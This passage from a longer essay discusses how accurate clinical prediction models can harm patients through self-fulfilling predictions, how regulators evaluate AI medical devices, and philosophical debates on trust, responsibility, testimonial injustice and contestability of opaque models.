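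The stable model in this example is accurate, but patients do worse with it than with the original. When the original model inaccurately predicted 40%, only 20% of patients returned to hospital.

### Accurate models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) shows that a model can become more accurate because it harms people. In the paper's example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients in the last stage of cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model uses tumour growth rate, because patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

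Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow group, but it raises six-month survival in the fast group from 20% to 40%. The model learns from records in which everyone received radiotherapy, and the hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

| | Predicted survival | Actual survival before | Actual survival after |
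|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's accuracy rises from 65% to 75% (it predicts survival for slow tumours and death for fast ones), and its AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the patients it predicted would do badly do even worse.

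Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after introduction is at least as high as before, and harmful if some group has worse outcomes under the new treatment policy. They prove that a model can be both. Their proof uses a simplified setting in which the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the model divides patients into two groups. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital gives it only to patients predicted to do well, the AUC cannot fall, even if the other patients have lost a treatment they used to receive. This holds whether the original AUC was high or low, so external validation before introduction cannot rule out such harm.

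AUC can also fall because a model is helping patients. Suppose that 30% of the patients a model labels high-risk and 10% of those it labels low-risk have heart attacks, and a hospital starts giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. With 100 patients in each group, the drug prevents 15 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that monitored only AUC might therefore withdraw this useful model, while it would keep the harmful radiotherapy model.

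Checking calibration helps, because it would show that the radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because it has changed nobody's outcome. A useful model must therefore lose some calibration, but so can a harmful one, so the hospital has to find out whether patients did better or worse than predicted. If it just retrains the radiotherapy model, the new version will correctly predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, and its predictions will stay accurate while the hospital continues to withhold treatment.

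Real hospitals face a more severe version of this problem with patients in a coma. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) discuss doctors who withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome. The patient then dies whether or not the prediction was right, so the records can't reveal a mistake. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such errors could also persist as medicine improves. If doctors follow a model that rules out ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients who have had stem-cell transplants, they may not notice when better machines could have saved those patients.

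Finding these errors requires evidence about what would have happened under the other decision. Researchers can get it from a trial that randomly assigns patients to be treated with or without the model's advice, or from earlier trials of the treatment. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital would have learned of the problem before using the model if a trial had compared treated and untreated patients with fast-growing tumours.

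### What regulators ask for

Regulators usually require less than a trial like MASAI. The US Food and Drug Administration clears most AI medical devices through the 510(k) process, in which the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers typically test the model on past cases, and some also compare how well doctors read images with and without it. Makers rarely have to run the kind of prospective trial against usual care that London recommends.

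The FDA doesn't require anyone to be able to explain a model's weights. In 2024, it published transparency principles with the British and Canadian regulators, under which makers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A maker can therefore obtain clearance for an opaque model if the other evidence is good enough.

An updated model needs its own evidence. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a maker can ask for approval of planned changes in advance. The request must describe each change, explain how the maker will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. If the FDA approves, the maker can release those updates without a new application. This addresses part of Genin and Grote's concern about changing models, but a test on past cases can't show how doctors will respond to the new version.

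After the MASAI results, Lång called for continuous monitoring of AI in screening programmes. Such monitoring can include checking predictions against outcomes, as the University of Michigan did with Epic's sepsis model, but that check would not reveal a model that harms patients through self-fulfilling predictions. A health system can learn more by introducing a model at some clinics before others, in random order, and comparing treatments and outcomes as well as accuracy. Clinics still waiting for the model serve as the comparison group.

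## Trust, reliance and the institutions around a model

Even a classifier that improves patients' health on average will fail some of them. A patient whose disease it missed may want to know who is responsible, and she can't learn that from figures about average benefit. Philosophers who ask whether people can trust a model or only rely on it are partly asking about this responsibility.

### What trust adds to reliance

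Durán and Pozzi (2025) survey this debate in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. Relying on something means expecting it to keep performing. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus an "extra factor", such as the other party's goodwill or commitment. A driver who relies on a car is disappointed when it won't start, but a person who trusts a friend feels betrayed when the friend reveals a secret, and can fairly ask for an explanation or an apology. Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the person trusted. Zholia Alemi's patients very likely trusted her, although she worked as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications.

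Several philosophers conclude that people can rely on AI but not trust it. Joshua Hatherley argues that relying on someone means predicting what they will do, while trusting them means judging that they *ought* to do it. A classifier doesn't know that anyone depends on it, so it can't have obligations to them. A less demanding account treats trust as a calculation that the other party will probably perform as expected, and a model can meet that condition. Mark Ryan objects that this is only reliance. Joanna Bryson worries that companies could use talk of trustworthy AI to blame their software for their own failures.

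Other philosophers think trust in AI is possible. Georg Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal form of agency to AI systems. They compare these systems to a type of key that its owner can't remove without locking the door, and that therefore helps enforce a rule. But a key can't be held responsible for anything, and Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency is enough for trust. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues think a doctor begins to trust a system when she relies on it without continuing to check it. Durán and Pozzi ask why stopping the checks should turn reliance into trust. Stopping the checks may also be unwise, since a model's accuracy can fall when a hospital changes its cameras or the developer updates the software.

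Philip Nickel argues that a doctor who lets a system answer some medical questions gives it limited authority and expects it to work as it should, but that its makers have the obligation to ensure it does. Margit Sutrop thinks that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions that develop and use it. Durán and Pozzi point out that developers can't always foresee what a system that learns will do. Developers therefore have reason to promise less or check more, but the system still has no obligations of its own. Nickel's and Sutrop's accounts are the most useful for a patient because she can use them to find someone who can answer her.

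### When a reliable system fails someone

Durán and Pozzi imagine a cancer diagnosis system that is usually right but classifies one patient with cancer as healthy. Under computational reliabilism, the system would still count as reliable. Any large screening programme will also miss some cases. At the error rates measured in India, screening 600,000 people for retinopathy would miss about 660 cases of severe disease.

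Suppose one of those patients goes blind. The developer says it published the error rate, the clinic says it followed the instructions, and the regulator says it approved the system on good evidence. All three may be right, and the doctor may have been fully justified in believing the all-clear. If the patient was merely relying on a device, she was unlucky. But if the clinic had committed to looking after her eyes, it still owes her an explanation, and perhaps treatment or compensation, even though the model performed as well as claimed.

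She also needs someone to find out whether this was one of the expected errors. If the clinic had bought new cameras without retesting the classifier, negligence might have caused her missed diagnosis. A single wrong grade looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, someone must have kept the photographs, recorded the software version and regraded a sample of recent all-clears. A clinic's promise to "take responsibility" for its classifier is therefore worth little unless it has assigned these jobs to particular people and given one of them the power to stop using the system.

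### Koskinen's argument about science

Scientists also depend on work they can't check, often because they lack a colleague's expertise. Many philosophers think this makes trust between scientists unavoidable. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) calls this position the necessary trust view. A scientist has to trust that her colleagues will not invent data, work carelessly or steal her ideas. Training, peer review and good records give her grounds for this trust, but these safeguards also depend on honest people.

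Koskinen argues that opaque AI doesn't fit this picture:

1. Scientists may depend on work they can't check only if they have good grounds to trust someone who can answer for it.
2. For an ordinary instrument, that person is someone who understands how it works, such as its designer.
3. Nobody can fully understand how some AI models reach their outputs.
4. So nobody can take full, informed responsibility for what those models do.
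5. So the necessary trust view can't explain why scientists may depend on them.

The gap is most serious when a task involves value judgements. A pathologist can tell her colleagues how she classified borderline slides, but nobody decided how a trained network would handle each one. The network's user may also fail to notice a bad decision. Researchers have printed a colourful patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. Koskinen remarks that a scientist would probably notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but could miss a less obvious error that was equally serious.

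Koskinen considers whether a scientist and a model could count as a single agent accountable for both. People rely on their own memories without knowing how memory works, so perhaps the scientist need not understand the model either. She replies that a scientific claim needs public reasons that others can examine, and that what went on in a researcher's head is not enough. For an opaque model, there may be no such reasons beyond a rough account produced afterwards.

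Koskinen concludes that a widely accepted account of scientific knowledge doesn't cover a growing part of science. She doesn't conclude that scientists should stop using these models, and she agrees with Duede that opacity does no harm when a model only suggests hypotheses.

### Whether people can answer for an opaque model

One reply to Koskinen is that scientists often don't need an opaque model. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, notes that transparent models often match complex ones when each input has a natural meaning, as the readable pneumonia model did. This reduces Koskinen's problem but helps much less with photographs or protein structures.

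Peters also argues that Koskinen asks too much of people who take responsibility. Parents don't fully understand why their three-year-old does things, but they are usually liable for the damage the child causes. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds, so if responsibility required full understanding, they couldn't answer even for their own conclusions. Peters thinks it is enough that developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. A stricter condition might help developers deny responsibility for their products.

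Koskinen answered that developers can be morally and legally responsible for a tool without being able to take informed *epistemic* responsibility for it, meaning responsibility for its outputs as knowledge. The example of the child supports her, because paying for a broken window doesn't enable a father to vouch for his son's story about who threw the ball.

In a second reply, *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that developers do have epistemic responsibility, because they choose the training data, test which features affect the outputs, and retrain the model when they find a fault. Some uncertainty will remain, as it does in all empirical science, so Peters thinks trust and responsibility should come in degrees. In addition to a good test record, he asks that developers work with scientific experts, keep monitoring the model, and provide explanations that are faithful enough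 for the purpose.

Peters is right that full understanding is too strict a condition, since nobody fully understands a colleague. But a developer can answer for a model only as far as she can honestly make promises about it. She can vouch that a classifier agreed with ophthalmologists on 97% of a particular set of photographs, and that her company will retest it after every update. Whether it handles every borderline photograph acceptably is beyond what she can promise, because she doesn't know which ones it treats as borderline or why. A research team can reduce this uncertainty by having people classify a sample of difficult cases and comparing the results. The team can then answer for the kinds of case it checked, but Koskinen's objection still applies to the rest.

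Another paper, *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers the protein model AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen, and argues that relying on an opaque system doesn't require trust. Biologists can compare its predictions with structures determined in laboratories, without trusting anyone to understand the network. But they still have to trust the people who determined and reported those structures. Scientists therefore still need to trust one another, though this example suggests they can place that trust in someone who tested the system, even if nobody understands it.

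A more radical response changes the account of knowledge. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) accepts that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge and gives up the assumption that scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque. It draws on Alexander Bird's theory that scientific knowledge need not belong to individual scientists. This account may suit a research community that can keep testing the predictions for years, but it is less help to a patient who has to decide now whether to accept a diagnosis.

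### Depending on other people's checks

Unlike a biologist, who can read the test results, most patients, job applicants and defendants can't judge whether a test set was large enough or free of leakage. Schmidt and Blatt count the public among those with an interest in whether a system works properly, and argue that people acting responsibly can't just assume that it does. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a more realistic division of labour, in which experts test, document and monitor the model, and everyone else is entitled to an assurance that they have done this properly. People already depend on experts in this way when they take a vaccine.

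The value of such an assurance depends on who gives it. A developer earns money from sales, an auditor may want the developer's business again, and a regulator may have to work from data that the developer supplied. If half of the systems on the market are reliable, an independent auditor's certificate could raise the chance that a system is reliable to 90%, as the hospital's test did in the earlier example. If a less independent auditor passes 95% of the reliable systems and 60% of the unreliable ones, its certificate raises that chance to only about 61%, though it may look the same to a patient.

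Companies can also choose what to reveal. Durán and Pozzi warn that the maker of COMPAS, a tool that scores people's risk of reoffending, could make it transparent in ways that suit the company. Outsiders found the weakness in Epic's first sepsis model because the University of Michigan had thousands of patient records and people who could analyse them, resources that a single patient lacks.

People's social position also affects how much reason they have to trust an assurance about a model. A mole classifier's average accuracy gives a dark-skinned patient little reason to trust it if it was developed mainly on white skin. Someone from a heavily policed district has good reason to doubt a risk score based on arrests. Doctors and officials who attribute such distrust to ignorance of statistics may be more mistaken about the statistics than the people who distrust the model.

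### When a score outweighs a person's word

Social position also affects whether people believe what someone says. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Durán and Pozzi give the example of people who distrust immigrants because a politician has called them criminals.

A score can have a similar effect. Doctors in the US use NarxCare to help decide who may have opioid painkillers. It calculates a risk score meant to predict whether a patient will become addicted to pain medication or misuse it. When it flagged the woman whose pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, the mistake was easy to explain, and she was best placed to explain it. But a high score suggests that a patient might lie to get drugs, so it gives a doctor a reason to doubt the explanation that would correct it. It also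 gives the doctor a reason to doubt what she says about her pain, though she was the main source of evidence about it.

Pozzi discusses such scores as a case of testimonial injustice in which doctors treat the score as a marker of whether a patient is trustworthy. The case differs from Fricker's usual examples because the doctor need not be prejudiced. He may sincerely think he is following the best available evidence, and if the score is accurate on average, it gives him some reason to be cautious, though not to stop listening. However accurate the score was, he could have called the vet to find out where the prescriptions came from, without taking the patient's word for it.

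### Justifying a belief and justifying a decision

Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, accept that reliability can justify believing an output that nobody can explain. They compare a classifier to an expert birdwatcher who recognises a flycatcher but can't say exactly how. The birdwatcher is justified because her method is reliable, and so is someone who uses an accurate bird classifier.

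A wrong risk score may keep a prisoner in jail longer, whereas mistaking a flycatcher for another bird does the bird no harm. Smart and colleagues argue that decisions with consequences like the prisoner's also need a moral justification. The person affected must be able to challenge the decision, and someone must be accountable for it, but a model's reliability provides neither. A prisoner can't tell the model about extenuating circumstances, and a reoffending rate among 10,000 similar prisoners doesn't show what would lead him in particular to reoffend. Smart and colleagues therefore want institutions to surround such models with carefully designed human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper".

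Their objection applies to readable models too. A points table that anyone can follow also gives only a rate for people like the prisoner, without accounting for his individual circumstances. A review board can hear his case even if the score came from a network that nobody understands. Whether he can challenge the decision therefore depends more on the institution than on the type of model, although a readable model makes it easier to see what to challenge.

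Such procedures can also make decisions more accurate. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people for drug misuse and is right about 950 of them. If an appeals process clears 40 of the 50 people wrongly flagged and mistakenly clears 10 of the 950 rightly flagged, wrong decisions fall from 50 to 20. This works because people have information the model lacks, such as whose prescriptions are on the record. It won't work if the reviewer just looks at the score again and agrees with it, as many radiologists did when researchers showed them wrong suggestions.

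### What someone needs in order to contest a decision

Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes that information about a model can serve, which people often run together.

| Purpose | What the information should show | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | That using the model is defensible for everyone it affects | Developers and the institutions that use the model |
| Recourse | How a person could get a better decision in future | The person affected |
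| Contestability | Grounds for demanding that an institution reverse a past decision | The person affected |

They set a moderate standard for the grounds in the last row. The information must show a possibility of error serious enough to start a review, but it need not prove that the decision was wrong.

Many researchers hope that counterfactual explanations can provide such information. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "the bank would have approved your loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". Most people can understand such an explanation, and a computer can generate one without anyone understanding the model.

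Huang and Grote discuss the case of Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was rejected for service jobs after taking personality tests. If a better test score would have got him an interview, he has the beginning of a discrimination claim. He would also have to show that his condition lowered his score but had little to do with how well he could do the job. Reports from his previous jobs could help with the second point, but another applicant with the same explanation might have none.

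An employer could also truthfully say that Behm would have got an interview with more work experience. A single decision usually has many counterfactual explanations, and those that help people contest it seldom help them plan. An applicant can follow advice to gain experience, while evidence that he would have got an interview if he were white helps him contest the decision, because the employer has no right to consider his race. Applicants who receive only the advice may spend a year gaining experience to satisfy an employer that discriminated against them. Employers have a motive to choose explanations this way, which Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

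Checking for discrimination can take many explanations, because characteristics can affect a decision in combination. A rejected Black woman might also have been rejected as a white woman or a Black man, but not as a white man. If there are three characteristics that an employer is not allowed to consider, each with one alternative, there are seven combinations to test, and with ten characteristics there are 1,023. Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model, so that the employer doesn't choose them all.

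They also point out that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. In the NarxCare case, "You would have had a lower score with fewer prescriptions" could be true of the model without revealing that some of the prescriptions were for animals. The woman needed to see the records behind her score and to reach someone with the authority to correct them.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that make certain important decisions automatically to let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Scholars disagree about whether this implies a right to an explanation. Huang and Grote limit their analysis to fully automated decisions, because a doctor or judge who consults a score adds another step that can go wrong. The person affected may then need to know how the professional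 used the score as well as how the model produced it.

### Whether people may demand reasons from an accurate system

Some philosophers reject a general right to explanation because it would hold algorithms to a higher standard than we hold most companies and public services. Others doubt that people without training could use the explanations. Kate Vredenburgh defends the right, arguing that people need information to stand up for their own interests.

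High accuracy doesn't remove that need. A person wrongly flagged by an accurate system is in the same position as one wrongly flagged by a poor system, but may find it harder to get anyone to listen. An accurate prediction can also be based on something that an institution has no right to use. Durán and Pozzi argue that a judge who sent someone to prison because of the curve of their nose would violate that person's right to a fair process. That would be wrong even if a classifier could predict crime from noses. People need to be able to ask what a decision was based on to find out whether it has this fault.

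People affected by a model's decision often need simpler reasons than an account of the network's weights. A rejected job applicant might need to know what data the employer used about her, what the model was predicting, and whether a different answer to one question would have changed the result. If nobody can tell whether the decision depended on something unlawful, a court could reasonably put the burden of proof on the employer, which chose the model.

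The demand for an explanation is weaker when a person can get the output itself checked. A prompt eye examination gives a patient with a surprising retinal grade most of what she needs, and helps her more than an explanation of the network would. A rejected job applicant can't get an equivalent check, because nobody will ever observe how well she would have done the job. She therefore has a much stronger claim to reasons, even if the employer's model is usually right.
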